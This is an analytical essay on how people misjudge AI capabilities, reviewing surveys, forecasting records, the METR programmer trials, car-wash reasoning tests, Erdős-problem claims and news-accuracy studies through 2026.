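The claim that 84% of Americans are "illiterate" about AI comes from a quiz by the Allen Institute for AI (AI2). *America needs AI literacy now* (DeCario, 2023) reports that 1,547 US adults answered 20 questions with "true", "false" or "don't know", and only 16% scored above 60%.

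GeekWire's *Survey suggests 84% of Americans are illiterate about AI* reports that AI2 and the polling firm Echelon Insights ran the survey online from July 13 to 15. That was in 2021, 16 months before ChatGPT came out, so the result is older than the article's date suggests. The sample matched the adult population on gender, age, race, education and region, so the survey's weakness isn't its sample.

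The survey's weakness is its outdated answer key. *U.S. Adults Fail AI 101*, an item in the AI researcher Andrew Ng's newsletter, reports that 79% of respondents said AI could write basic software by itself, which AI2 counted as wrong. Since then, AI agents have rewritten all of Bun, a JavaScript runtime. With the key corrected, the same responses would raise the share of people who got this question right from at most 21% to 79%.

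Another 70% lost a point for thinking that AI is a single program that can do many different tasks, such as completing sentences and controlling robots. DeCario explained that AI programs could perform only narrow, well-specified tasks. That was a reasonable description in 2021, but a single model now writes essays, proves theorems and operates a computer. An updated answer key would probably raise the pass rate, though nobody can calculate the increase without each person's answers.

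Some questions had no clear answer even in 2021. One was whether AI could analyse chest X-rays at least as accurately as a radiologist. Ng had helped develop a system that matched radiologists in a study, but leaned towards "don't know" because such systems often do worse outside the laboratory.

Many respondents did underestimate AI on one quiz question. Only about half knew that AI could beat top chess players, 24 years after IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world champion.

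### How much people know about chatbots

More recent surveys find that most people know what a chatbot is for but not how it works. In August 2025, the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research polled 2,301 US adults and published the full data. Mishra (2026) analysed the data in *How do people think AI works?*. Of those polled, 86% knew that chatbots write text and answer questions, but only 39% knew that AI learns to write by processing huge amounts of text. A third thought programmers had written rules for it.

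The poll also asked what AI is doing when it answers a question:

| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Looking up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
| Guessing which words should come next, from patterns it learned (correct) | 28% |
| Following a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| Passing on an answer that a person writes in the background | 6% |

Guessing at random among the four options would give 25% correct answers. Regular AI users did no better than anyone else, at 27%. The database answer is a little less wrong than it looks, because a chatbot with web search looks things up before writing.

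Only 51% could say what "hallucination" means when applied to AI. The question tests vocabulary as much as understanding, which weakens Mishra's conclusion that half the public doesn't know AI can make things up. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) reports that 70% of 1,503 US adults surveyed in May 2025 said generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. Many people evidently know about the problem without knowing the term.

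The same caution applies to a YouGov (2026) question about what "LLM" stands for, because someone can use Codex all day without needing to know. Of the 1,000 Americans asked on April 7, 34% knew that it means "large language model" and 48% weren't sure. The share who knew was 60% among Generation Z and 18% among baby boomers. It was 41% among daily users of AI, but the sample included only about 180 of them, so the margin of error on that figure is about seven points either way.

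### What people think AI can do now

Survey questions about AI's abilities often have no right answer. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) reports that 25.6% of Americans think generative AI can distinguish between true and false, and 22.3% think it can make the right decisions without human supervision.

Whether the 25.6% are wrong depends on the kind of question they had in mind. The seven chat systems that Wang and colleagues tested averaged 89% on questions that invite common misconceptions and 46% on expert-level facts. "Yes" is a fair answer for someone thinking of the first kind, and "no" for someone thinking of the second. The belief that AI makes mistakes "at least sometimes" is more likely to be right, but only because it is so vague that it would be true of a chatbot that was wrong once in a thousand answers or once in three.

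People also have different technologies in mind when they answer questions about AI. In February 2026, the Pew Research Center asked 5,119 US adults which technology first comes to mind when they think of AI (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *What do Americans think AI is?*). About three in ten named chatbots, and 8% named robots or science fiction. Pew didn't test what people think AI can do, but its results help explain why answers to questions about AI's capability are hard to interpret. Of the adults surveyed, 48% had heard or read a lot about AI, up from 26% in 2022. Yet 51% didn't use chatbots at all, so their impressions must come from elsewhere.

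Researchers and the public seem to differ on what AI needs to do certain jobs. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey of 825 US adults and 582 AI researchers. Most of the public thought AI would need subjective experience, the ability to perceive and feel from a first-person point of view, to perform at human level as a therapist, a judge or an author of complex books. The researchers did not reach a majority for any task on the survey's list.

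The median member of the public also put the chance that AI already had subjective experience at 5%. These answers suggest that many people didn't expect the AI of 2024 to match a human therapist or judge. But the survey didn't include a direct question about this, and the researchers' view can't settle whether the public was wrong, because nobody knows whether the researchers are right.

*What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) took a more concrete approach, showing 960 US participants a situation and asking what could go wrong. Participants came up with a wider range of risks than earlier research had suggested, but the results also indicate that people can be good at using generative AI while unaware of harmful ways companies develop it.

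### What people conclude from one answer

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) comes closest to testing people's beliefs about AI against its performance, through an experiment on how people generalise. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw its answer to a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements across 79 kinds of task.

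For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing a model's answer to one didn't change anyone's mind about how it would do on the other. Seeing a model answer a question about a television comedy, for instance, didn't change what people expected of its arithmetic. To get more useful data, the researchers concentrated on pairs likely to change beliefs, then trained a small language model to predict people's reactions to new pairs.

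People were more likely to change their estimate after a wrong answer (a predicted 46% chance) than after a right one (32%). Wrong answers to easy questions were especially damaging. If a model got a basic question about colours right, people thought no better of its chemistry, but if it got the question wrong, they were more likely to revise their view of its chemistry too.

Judging ability on one task from performance on another works less well for language models than for people, since a person who fails at simple sums probably can't do calculus. After Llama-2 solved an economics problem, people became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, which it then got wrong. Llama-2 also tracked the positions of players in a football match correctly but failed on an almost identical question.

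Vafa and colleagues scored people's expectations of eight models with this formula:

score = yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

Here y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, b is the person's estimate of the chance of a correct answer, and α is how much more misplaced trust matters than a missed opportunity. The researchers average the scores and divide by the maximum, so perfect predictions score 1. Someone who answered "50%" to everything would score 0.5.

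| Model | Both errors count equally (α = 1) | Misplaced trust counts 99 times as much (α = 99) |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 fits people's expectations best when both errors count equally, but it ranks last when misplaced trust is very harmful, as it might be with medical advice. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence.

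The ranking in the last column is weak evidence for that conclusion, because the scores differ by at most 0.013 and each comes from a sample of only 500 pairs of questions. The level of the scores matters more. With α at 99, a score depends almost entirely on the questions the model gets wrong, so 0.38 means that people gave the model roughly a 60% chance of being right on those questions. People were about equally overconfident in all eight models.

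The effect that Vafa and colleagues describe is possible in principle, though. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and advanced calculus but always fails at basic calculus. A user has ten questions of each type. The user soon learns to trust the first model only with arithmetic, and gets ten right answers and none wrong. The user sees the second model do advanced calculus, so trusts it with all 30 questions, and gets 20 right and ten wrong. The second model does at least as well as the first on every question, but the user ends up with more wrong answers.

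These results are limited because the scores use predicted reactions instead of direct ones, people saw only one answer before judging, and the models are now several generations old. People who have used chatbots for years may generalise differently.

### Programmers who thought AI had made them faster

Experts can also badly misjudge the AI they use in their own work. METR tested this in a randomised trial between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers completed 246 tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years, according to the abstract reproduced in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. METR randomly allowed or barred AI for each task. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

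Tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). METR (2026) reports that the programmers overestimated how much time AI saved them by 40 percentage points on average, which implies they thought it had cut their time by about 20%.

The trial measured how useful the tools were to particular people on particular projects, so it is weak evidence of what the models could do alone. But it does show that people can misjudge a paid product even when they use it daily in a field they know well.

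METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. As METR reported in February 2026, the results now leaned the other way:

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, returning programmers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
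| Second trial, new programmers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both of the newer intervals include zero, and METR considers the data unreliable. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. The trial therefore probably missed the people and tasks that gained most from AI, and METR thinks the true speed-up was likely larger.

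Anyone who still cites the first trial as proof that AI slows programmers down is relying on outdated evidence. It isn't clear whether programmers still overestimate their gains by as much, because METR's report on the second trial doesn't compare perceived and actual speed.

There are some signs that people overestimate how much AI speeds up their work. In a METR survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, the median respondent said that AI made them three times as fast. That would mean tasks took 67% less time, a much larger reduction than even the favourable end of either interval in the second trial. The people, tools and tasks were different, so the comparison is rough. Respondents gave lower figures, between 1.4 and 2 times, when METR asked about the value of their work instead of its speed.

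METR also examined seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew about the first trial.

### Forecasts of AI progress

Forecasts are easier to check than impressions, because the forecaster has to name a task and a date. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people for predictions on many subjects, including AI. Some were experts in the field concerned, and others were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what then happened in AI:

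| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Unlikely events sometimes happen, so a low probability on one question proves little. Low probabilities on all four questions are stronger evidence, but the questions aren't independent, because the same general improvement in language models raised the results on all of them.

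Although the forecasters underestimated progress in some fields, they were too optimistic about clean energy. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. A sample of educated members of the public did much worse across all subjects combined, scoring level with the bottom 3% of the main participants. The institute gives no separate score for the public's AI forecasts.

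People who follow AI closely have done better over short periods. The website AI Digest collected predictions for the end of 2025 from 421 people, most of them with some experience in AI. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the outcomes:

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
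|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is an expert's level) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (operating a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

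The survey's forecasters were very close on two of the tests and too optimistic about one. Their largest test error was on hacking. They gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to High, which it did. Their revenue forecast was just over half the actual amount, partly because the survey had quoted an out-of-date starting figure.

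Forecasts for 2026 underestimated AI progress even more. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reviews predictions by experts, superforecasters, the public and company leaders. In the second half of 2025, Todd himself forecast that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. His forecast was higher than most people's, but AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

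AI improved just as fast at programming. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected AI to score at least 60% on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro by 2030. Todd puts the score at 53% by the end of 2025.

Todd's review probably exaggerates the pattern somewhat, because Todd wrote it in October, when a forecast for the end of 2026 could already have proved too low but couldn't yet have proved too high. That bias can't explain the gap between 94% and 32%, though. Most of the forecasters also correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and Todd agrees that there hasn't been one.

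### The surprise in mathematics

The largest recorded forecasting error concerns the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions in mathematics, each with a $1 million prize. Todd cites a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an unsolved problem of that kind. The median estimate was about 2054.

OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. On November 20, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Anthropic's Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines of computer-checkable code and that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs the next day.

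Later forecasts were better but still too slow. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one of these problems, or substantially help to, by 2040. That forecast looks reasonable, since the event did happen before 2040, but the panel's 10% estimate for 2027 was too low. Todd had put that chance at 7%.

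The wording of a question can decide whether a forecast was wrong. In mid-2026, the median forecast for *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), a question on the public forecasting site Metaculus, was December 2035. But only 17 people had contributed, and the question requires that the AI work independently and that the solution be published in a peer-reviewed journal. Alpöge's proof with Claude was surprising, but it doesn't meet those terms.

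*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) describes even most professional mathematicians as shocked and disoriented by the year's AI results. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that, a week before the proof, forecasters still expected the hypothesis to remain unproven until 2035.

### Forecasts that were too fast

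Some well-known predictions erred in the other direction. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an unsigned website, had settled five public forecasts by September and judged four of them to have missed:

- Geoffrey Hinton's, that AI would make radiologists obsolete.
- Elon Musk's, that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- Sam Altman's, that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.
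- That of Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, that AI would write 90% of code by 2025.

Five forecasts are far too few to calculate a success rate, especially since the site deliberately picks the loudest ones. The misses also differ in size, since a forecast that comes true a year late is much less wrong than one that is off by decades. In Todd's review, AI company leaders were the main group that was too optimistic, and only slightly. Developments they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

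People who know AI mainly from news reports may hear the boldest forecasts, see them fail, and conclude that progress is slow. But the typical expert forecast was wrong because progress was faster than experts expected.

### Why there is no single error rate

The best available figures for the four kinds of error measure different things, so averaging them would be meaningless:

| Kind of error | Best partial figure | What it measures |
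|---|---|---|
| Ignorance of how AI works | 72% | US adults who gave a wrong account of how AI answers a question, August 2025 (Mishra) |
| Underestimate | About half | US adults who didn't know that AI could beat top chess players, July 2021 (AI2) |
| Overestimate of a model | Roughly 60% | Average confidence in answers that were in fact wrong, models up to GPT-4 (Vafa and colleagues) |
| Overestimate of AI's usefulness | 40 points | Gap between perceived and actual time saved by 16 programmers, early 2025 (METR) |
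| Forecast of slower progress | 24.6% | Average probability that experts gave to four AI results that happened (Forecasting Research Institute) |

Even in a perfect survey, the share of impressions found to be wrong would depend on the tasks chosen. Most errors would be underestimates if half the questions were about chess and school mathematics, but probably overestimates if half were about obscure facts or long office projects. A useful study would have to choose tasks that people use AI for, specify an AI configuration, and test it in the same week as surveying people's expectations of it.

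Such a study should also compare free users with paying ones, which no published survey seems to have done. The closest is a Morning Consult poll from late May. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) reports that the poll found large differences between heavy users and the general public. But heavy use doesn't imply paid access, because someone can use the free version for hours a day, and an occasional user may have a paid account through work.

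In the same poll, more than a quarter of Americans said they had acted on an AI answer in the past week without checking it. The published summary doesn't separate cases where this is reasonable, such as a pasta recipe, from cases where it is risky, such as a drug dose.

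## Why do impressions go wrong, and what corrects them?

Most people judge AI by the version and tasks they happened to try. They are likely to underrate it if they last used a free chatbot in 2025, and to overrate it if they mostly hear about successes that AI companies announce. Running the same task on two versions can correct such mistakes, but using AI more often doesn't reliably do so.

### Karpathy's argument

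In April 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, a member of OpenAI's founding team, argued that people impressed by AI and people who laughed at it were talking past each other. In his post, which Willison quoted in part, he gave two explanations. One was that many people had tried free ChatGPT at some point in the previous year and still judged AI by it. The other was that even people with a $200 subscription could miss the biggest improvements, because these were in programming, mathematics and research rather than in searching, writing and advice.

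Karpathy thought technical work had improved most because software can check the results. Developers can train a model on the programs it writes that pass their tests, but a wedding speech is harder to score. Programming is also worth more to business customers, so AI companies assign more staff to it.

The evidence for the first explanation is stronger on old models than on free ones. Tang (2026), in *BrainBench*, put 100 questions that should be easy for people to eight models. These are the results for seven of them:

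| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 39.7% |
| GPT-4o | 39.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.7% |
| GPT-5.4 with extended thinking | 74.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (small) | 74.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (large) | 77.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking | 80.3% |

GPT-5.4 scored 31 points more than GPT-4o, which was free ChatGPT's default model in mid-2025. Extended thinking added about three points, as did choosing Anthropic's large model over its small one. The 31-point gap is too large to be chance, but three points could easily be chance in a test of this size, especially since Tang's totals imply three runs per question, not the ten the text describes. For questions like these, an impression formed a year ago is much more misleading than one formed by using a free tier.

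Karpathy's second explanation fits the results for the GPT-5.6 family, in which the small model nearly matched the flagship on science questions but scored only 38% as high on long genetic analyses. It also fits a company chart, reproduced by Willison, in which the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. OpenAI's researchers have good reason to use their employer's product, so the chart is better evidence of how much technical work has changed than of how much it has benefited.

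### Why ordinary questions hide improvements

Everyday answers have improved too, but the improvement is hard to notice. In OpenAI's August test, answers with a factual error were less than half as common with GPT-5.6 Luna or Sol as with the previous free default. If the old model made a factual error in 10% of its answers, someone who asked ten questions would have a 35% chance of getting no factual errors from the old model, 68% from Luna and 72% from Sol.

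This person would have to ask each model about 15,000 questions, and check every answer, to tell Luna from Sol with reasonable confidence. But a few attempts at AISI's hardest simulated network were enough to separate GPT-6 Astra from GPT-5.6 Sol. So a subscriber who says the paid model seems no better may describe their own use accurately and still be badly wrong about what the stronger model can do.

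### Should I walk or drive to the car wash?

In February 2026, a Mastodon user asked four chatbots whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, Claude, Mistral and Perplexity all said to walk. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. The question spread quickly, and many people took the answers as proof that AI can't reason.

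Wunderlich (2026), in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, put the question to each model ten times through the API, with default settings. Five models were right every time, 15 were right sometimes and 33 never were. Some of the results are surprising:

| Model | Correct answers in ten tries |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite (small and older) | 10 |
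| GPT-5 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 0 |

Neither a model's age nor its size predicts these scores well. A single try would also have been misleading, since 11 models got the question right in an earlier test that asked each of them once. One of them, Perplexity's Sonar, had argued that walking burns calories and that producing food pollutes more than driving 50 metres. In the ten later runs, it made much the same argument but concluded each time that the user should walk.

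Wunderlich's company, Opper, sells software that gives models better context, so it benefits from showing that models fail without it. But it also considered the objection that people might fail too. Of 10,000 people who had to choose between the two answers, 71.5% chose driving, which was better than 46 of the 53 models did. Still, if a wrong answer shows that a model can't reason, it shows the same about the 28.5% of people who chose wrongly.

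Reasoning settings explain some of the failures. *The Carwash Test, Part II*, by chorrocks, describes asking the chat apps a similar question in spring 2026, once per setting. On a paid ChatGPT Plus account, GPT-5.2, 5.3, 5.4 and 5.5 all failed with thinking off and gave the same answer word for word. With thinking on, all but GPT-5.4 passed. Default API settings also differ in how much reasoning they allow, which may be why GPT-5 beat its successors in Wunderlich's test.

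More thinking didn't always fix the problem, though. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus failed at all three of its settings. xAI's Grok 4.3 failed when the app chose the amount of thinking, but passed in both its fast and expert modes. In *BrainBench*, with extended thinking, GPT-5.4 gave two more correct answers out of 15 on questions of this type, and Claude Opus 4.6 gave one fewer.

The text around the question can also affect whether a model answers correctly. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right in all 20 tries when it had only a short set of reasoning instructions. When the researchers put the same instructions inside two longer prompts meant for a commercial product, it was right in 6 of 20 tries with one prompt and in none with the other.

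So the free version was only part of the problem. A free user who subscribed to Plus for $20 and chose GPT-5.4 with thinking on would have gotten the same wrong answer. In IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, the scientist Chris Hay attributes the failures to small models and models with thinking off, which is only partly right. His colleague Marina Danilevsky adds that the question no longer works because models have learned it, but many models still failed it in May.

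### What the car wash question measures

A model may answer "drive" because it is biased towards driving, not because it has inferred that the car has to be at the car wash. To tell the difference, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, compared pairs of questions in which a small change reverses the right answer. For example, someone going to the car wash only to buy a gift card should walk.

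The researchers first tested seven models whose internal probabilities they could read, varying the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. Six preferred walking to a car wash 100 metres away and switched to driving only between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The need for the car made driving more likely at every distance, but it was treated as one factor alongside distance when it should have ruled out walking. The seventh model always chose driving, apparently because it had little preference for walking even to a coffee shop 10 metres away.

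The researchers then wrote 100 pairs of everyday questions, checked them with human raters, and scored ten models with this formula:

S = A − R

A is how often the model chooses the cautious option, such as driving, when a hidden condition requires it. R is how often it chooses that option when nothing requires it. A perfect score is 1, and a model that always says "drive" scores 0. The human raters scored 0.87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.82 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.61. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro scored higher than the human raters, at 0.88. Claude Opus 4.6 was right every time the condition applied, so it would have looked perfect on trick questions alone. But it also chose the cautious option in 18% of the cases that didn't require it.

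In July 2026, the hardest questions were still the car wash type, in which an object has to be at the destination. The ten models answered these correctly 73% of the time, compared with 92% to 100% for questions with other kinds of hidden condition. GPT-5.4 scored 47%. None of these tests included GPT-6 or Claude Fable 5, so the newest models may do better.

This unevenness misleads people because it is unlike human ability. An adult who forgot to take the car to the car wash would be a poor choice to restructure a large program, but the same inference doesn't hold for a model. Vafa and colleagues found that people often draw it anyway.

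### How striking failures reach an audience

People are more likely to post a chatbot's absurd answer than a routine correct one, such as a conversion of ounces to grams, so the answers seen online aren't a random sample. If each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users asked one question a week, and one answer in a million was absurd, people would have 1,200 absurd answers a week to share.

Some people deliberately look for chatbot failures. IBM's article describes a video by Phil Nguyen, who is known for trying to trip up chatbots with odd questions. Nguyen told several of them about a cup with a sealed top and an open bottom, and they answered that nobody could drink from it. When Nguyen turned the cup the right way up on camera, ChatGPT replied that it must be reversible. The clip shows a weakness, but not how often an ordinary user would run into one.

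Researchers select failures too. For *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) built 1,145 trap questions by generating candidates, trying them on a strong model and keeping ones it got wrong. The best of the 12 models tested, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap only 54.8% of the time. They state that the test is meant to expose weaknesses, not to estimate how common they are in everyday use. A headline that used this result to claim that AI fails nearly half of all common-sense questions would therefore be false.

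### The ten Erdős problems

Successes can mislead in the same way. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed more than a thousand problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom catalogues on a website. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems.

GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved the problems. As The Decoder explains, "open" on Bloom's site meant that Bloom didn't know of a solution. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, the mathematician Mark Sellke had earlier described the problems as "listed as open", and Weil changed that to "previously unsolved". Weil deleted his post after Bloom objected. Sebastien Bubeck, whose posts had helped start the confusion, later wrote that the exciting part was how well GPT-5 could help researchers find and connect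 existing knowledge. The critic Gary Marcus quotes that explanation alongside a complaint about an earlier OpenAI claim.

Some readers then overcorrected. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, took the blunder as a sign that OpenAI's path to superintelligence was getting "ever fuzzier". But a false announcement of success isn't evidence that success is far away. Within ten months, AI had solved Erdős problems that really were open, including the unit distance conjecture. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November 2026.

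The achievement is easy to overstate even now. For Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Bloom chose 68 important problems that were still unsolved in August. He estimated that AI had solved only about three to five others of that standard by then. Epoch AI gave five models one attempt at each problem, with a $300 budget per attempt. GPT-6 Astra solved two and the other four solved none.

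With more attempts and larger budgets, Astra solved five problems in total. The successful runs cost between $47 and $1,384 each, but all the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per problem solved. Someone who saw only the successful runs would think a major result costs a few hundred dollars. Epoch AI notes that AI companies have released little information about the failed attempts behind their best results.

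The test may also understate Astra's mathematical ability, because it required proofs in Lean, a language that lets software check them. When an OpenAI model settled the unit distance conjecture, the written proof was 18 pages long, and a later Lean version was 1.2 million lines.

### Old results in new publications

AI products change during the time it takes to study them carefully. The best-known study of chatbots and news is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters. Journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries judged 2,709 answers to 30 common questions, such as why Justin Trudeau resigned, and found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers.

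The answers came from free versions at their default settings between May 24 and June 10, 2025. For ChatGPT, that meant GPT-4o, a model from May 2024. By the time the study came out in October, free ChatGPT used GPT-5. In July 2026, 13 months after the tests, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the 45% figure.

In its report, the EBU lists the old and new versions side by side and explains that it tested free products because most people use them and should get reliable news without paying. The 45% figure is therefore a reasonable estimate for free assistants in mid-2025, but not for AI in 2026 or for paid versions at any date.

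The study's published counts also show how much the result depended on the product:

| Assistant | Significant accuracy problems | Significant sourcing problems |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 20% | 24% |
| Copilot | 18% | 15% |
| Gemini | 14% | 72% |
| Perplexity | 16% | 15% |

Gemini was the most accurate of the four but by far the worst at giving sources. Sourcing was a significant problem in 31% of all answers, but in only 18% when Gemini's answers were excluded. Google could therefore have changed the headline figure a great deal with one fix.

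Follow-ups have been slow, partly because a journalist could need several hours to check a single answer. The BBC's own answers in this study were somewhat better on some measures than in its first test, published in February 2025. EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to repeat the research regularly, but the July 2026 appeal relied on the old numbers.

Huo (2026), in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*, reports that NPR and NewsGuard tested chatbots in summer 2026 on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. This doesn't show that the problems in the EBU study have gone away, because repeating propaganda is a different fault from misquoting a broadcaster. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* is the first in a planned series of reports on chatbots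 by Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity. The series should make trends easier to follow.

Academic papers have the same problem. The July 2026 paper by Wu and colleagues included DeepSeek-R1, which was released in January 2025. Its newest OpenAI model was GPT-5.5, although OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on July 9. *BrainBench*, from March 2026, included GPT-4o. Researchers sometimes choose old models on purpose, as Tang did to show progress, and a few papers can't establish how old the models in published research usually are. But a reader who assumes that a paper's models are as recent as the paper can easily be wrong by a year or more.

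Old results can also make AI look better than it is. In chorrocks's tests, Mistral's chatbot got the car wash question right in two of three modes in March. In May, after Mistral changed the default model, the chatbot didn't get it right in any mode.

### Is the "capability gap" an excuse?

The technology analyst Benedict Evans is sceptical of the idea that people don't appreciate what AI can do. In a passage that Willison quoted in February 2026, Evans argues that AI hasn't changed the life of someone who opens it once or twice a week and has no everyday use for it. OpenAI calls the difference between what its models can do and what people do with them a "capability gap". Evans says this looks like "a way to avoid saying that you don't have clear product-market fit", meaning a product that enough people need.

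Evans and Karpathy can both be right, because a model may be superb at restructuring programs but useless to someone who never writes them. ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users don't refute Evans, since that figure includes anyone who opens it once a week. Few of them pay, and in August 2025 even most Plus subscribers didn't use the reasoning models on a given day.

But low demand isn't evidence of low capability. GPT-6.2 Astra can break into a hardened company network, even though most people have no need to do that. Evans's point is about whether OpenAI has a good business, which matters little for judging how dangerous its strongest model is.

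The commercial incentive still deserves suspicion, because a company that sells better versions gains whenever people blame a failure on the free one. If nobody checks, people can excuse any mistake by saying "you should have used the paid model." Whoever makes that claim can easily check it by running the same task and publishing the result, along with the model and settings used. The stronger model did make the difference on AISI's network, but on the car wash question the thinking setting often mattered more than the price.

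Evans also expected advertising to help OpenAI pay for giving free users its most powerful models. By December that hadn't happened, and free users had the smallest model in the range.

### What changes people's minds

In an experiment by Vafa and colleagues, one answer rarely changed what people expected on an unrelated question, which suggests that a demonstration has a narrow effect. An official who watches an agent write a program may therefore think no better of its ability to analyse a contract. The official may also lose confidence in both abilities after one silly mistake.

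Hands-on use doesn't reliably correct wrong impressions either. The programmers in METR's first trial misjudged whether AI had saved them time, even on their own projects. They could see whether the code worked, but not how long the same task would have taken without AI.

Trying a different kind of AI may correct people's impressions more than using the same kind for longer. Karpathy passed on a suggestion that the agent software OpenClaw caused such a stir because it gave many non-technical people, who had known AI only as the ChatGPT website, their first experience of the latest agents. This is plausible but anecdotal, and the people who installed OpenClaw were probably already keener on AI than most.

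Information works best when it is specific. Bloom, who ran the list, identified the exact mistake, which led Weil to delete the claim. A general warning that AI companies exaggerate would have been harder to act on, and someone could have used it just as easily to dismiss the genuine proofs a year later.

Government officials' misjudgements could matter more than most people's, but neither Vafa and colleagues nor METR set out to study them. A direct experiment would randomly assign officials to spend an hour with either a frontier agent or the free chatbot, working on tasks from their own jobs. Before and after the session, both groups would predict which further tasks AI could do, and the researchers would then test the predictions by running those tasks. Asking only whether the officials were more impressed afterwards wouldn't be enough, because a good demonstration can also make people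 overconfident.

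## How far ahead are models the public cannot use, and how long does the lead last?

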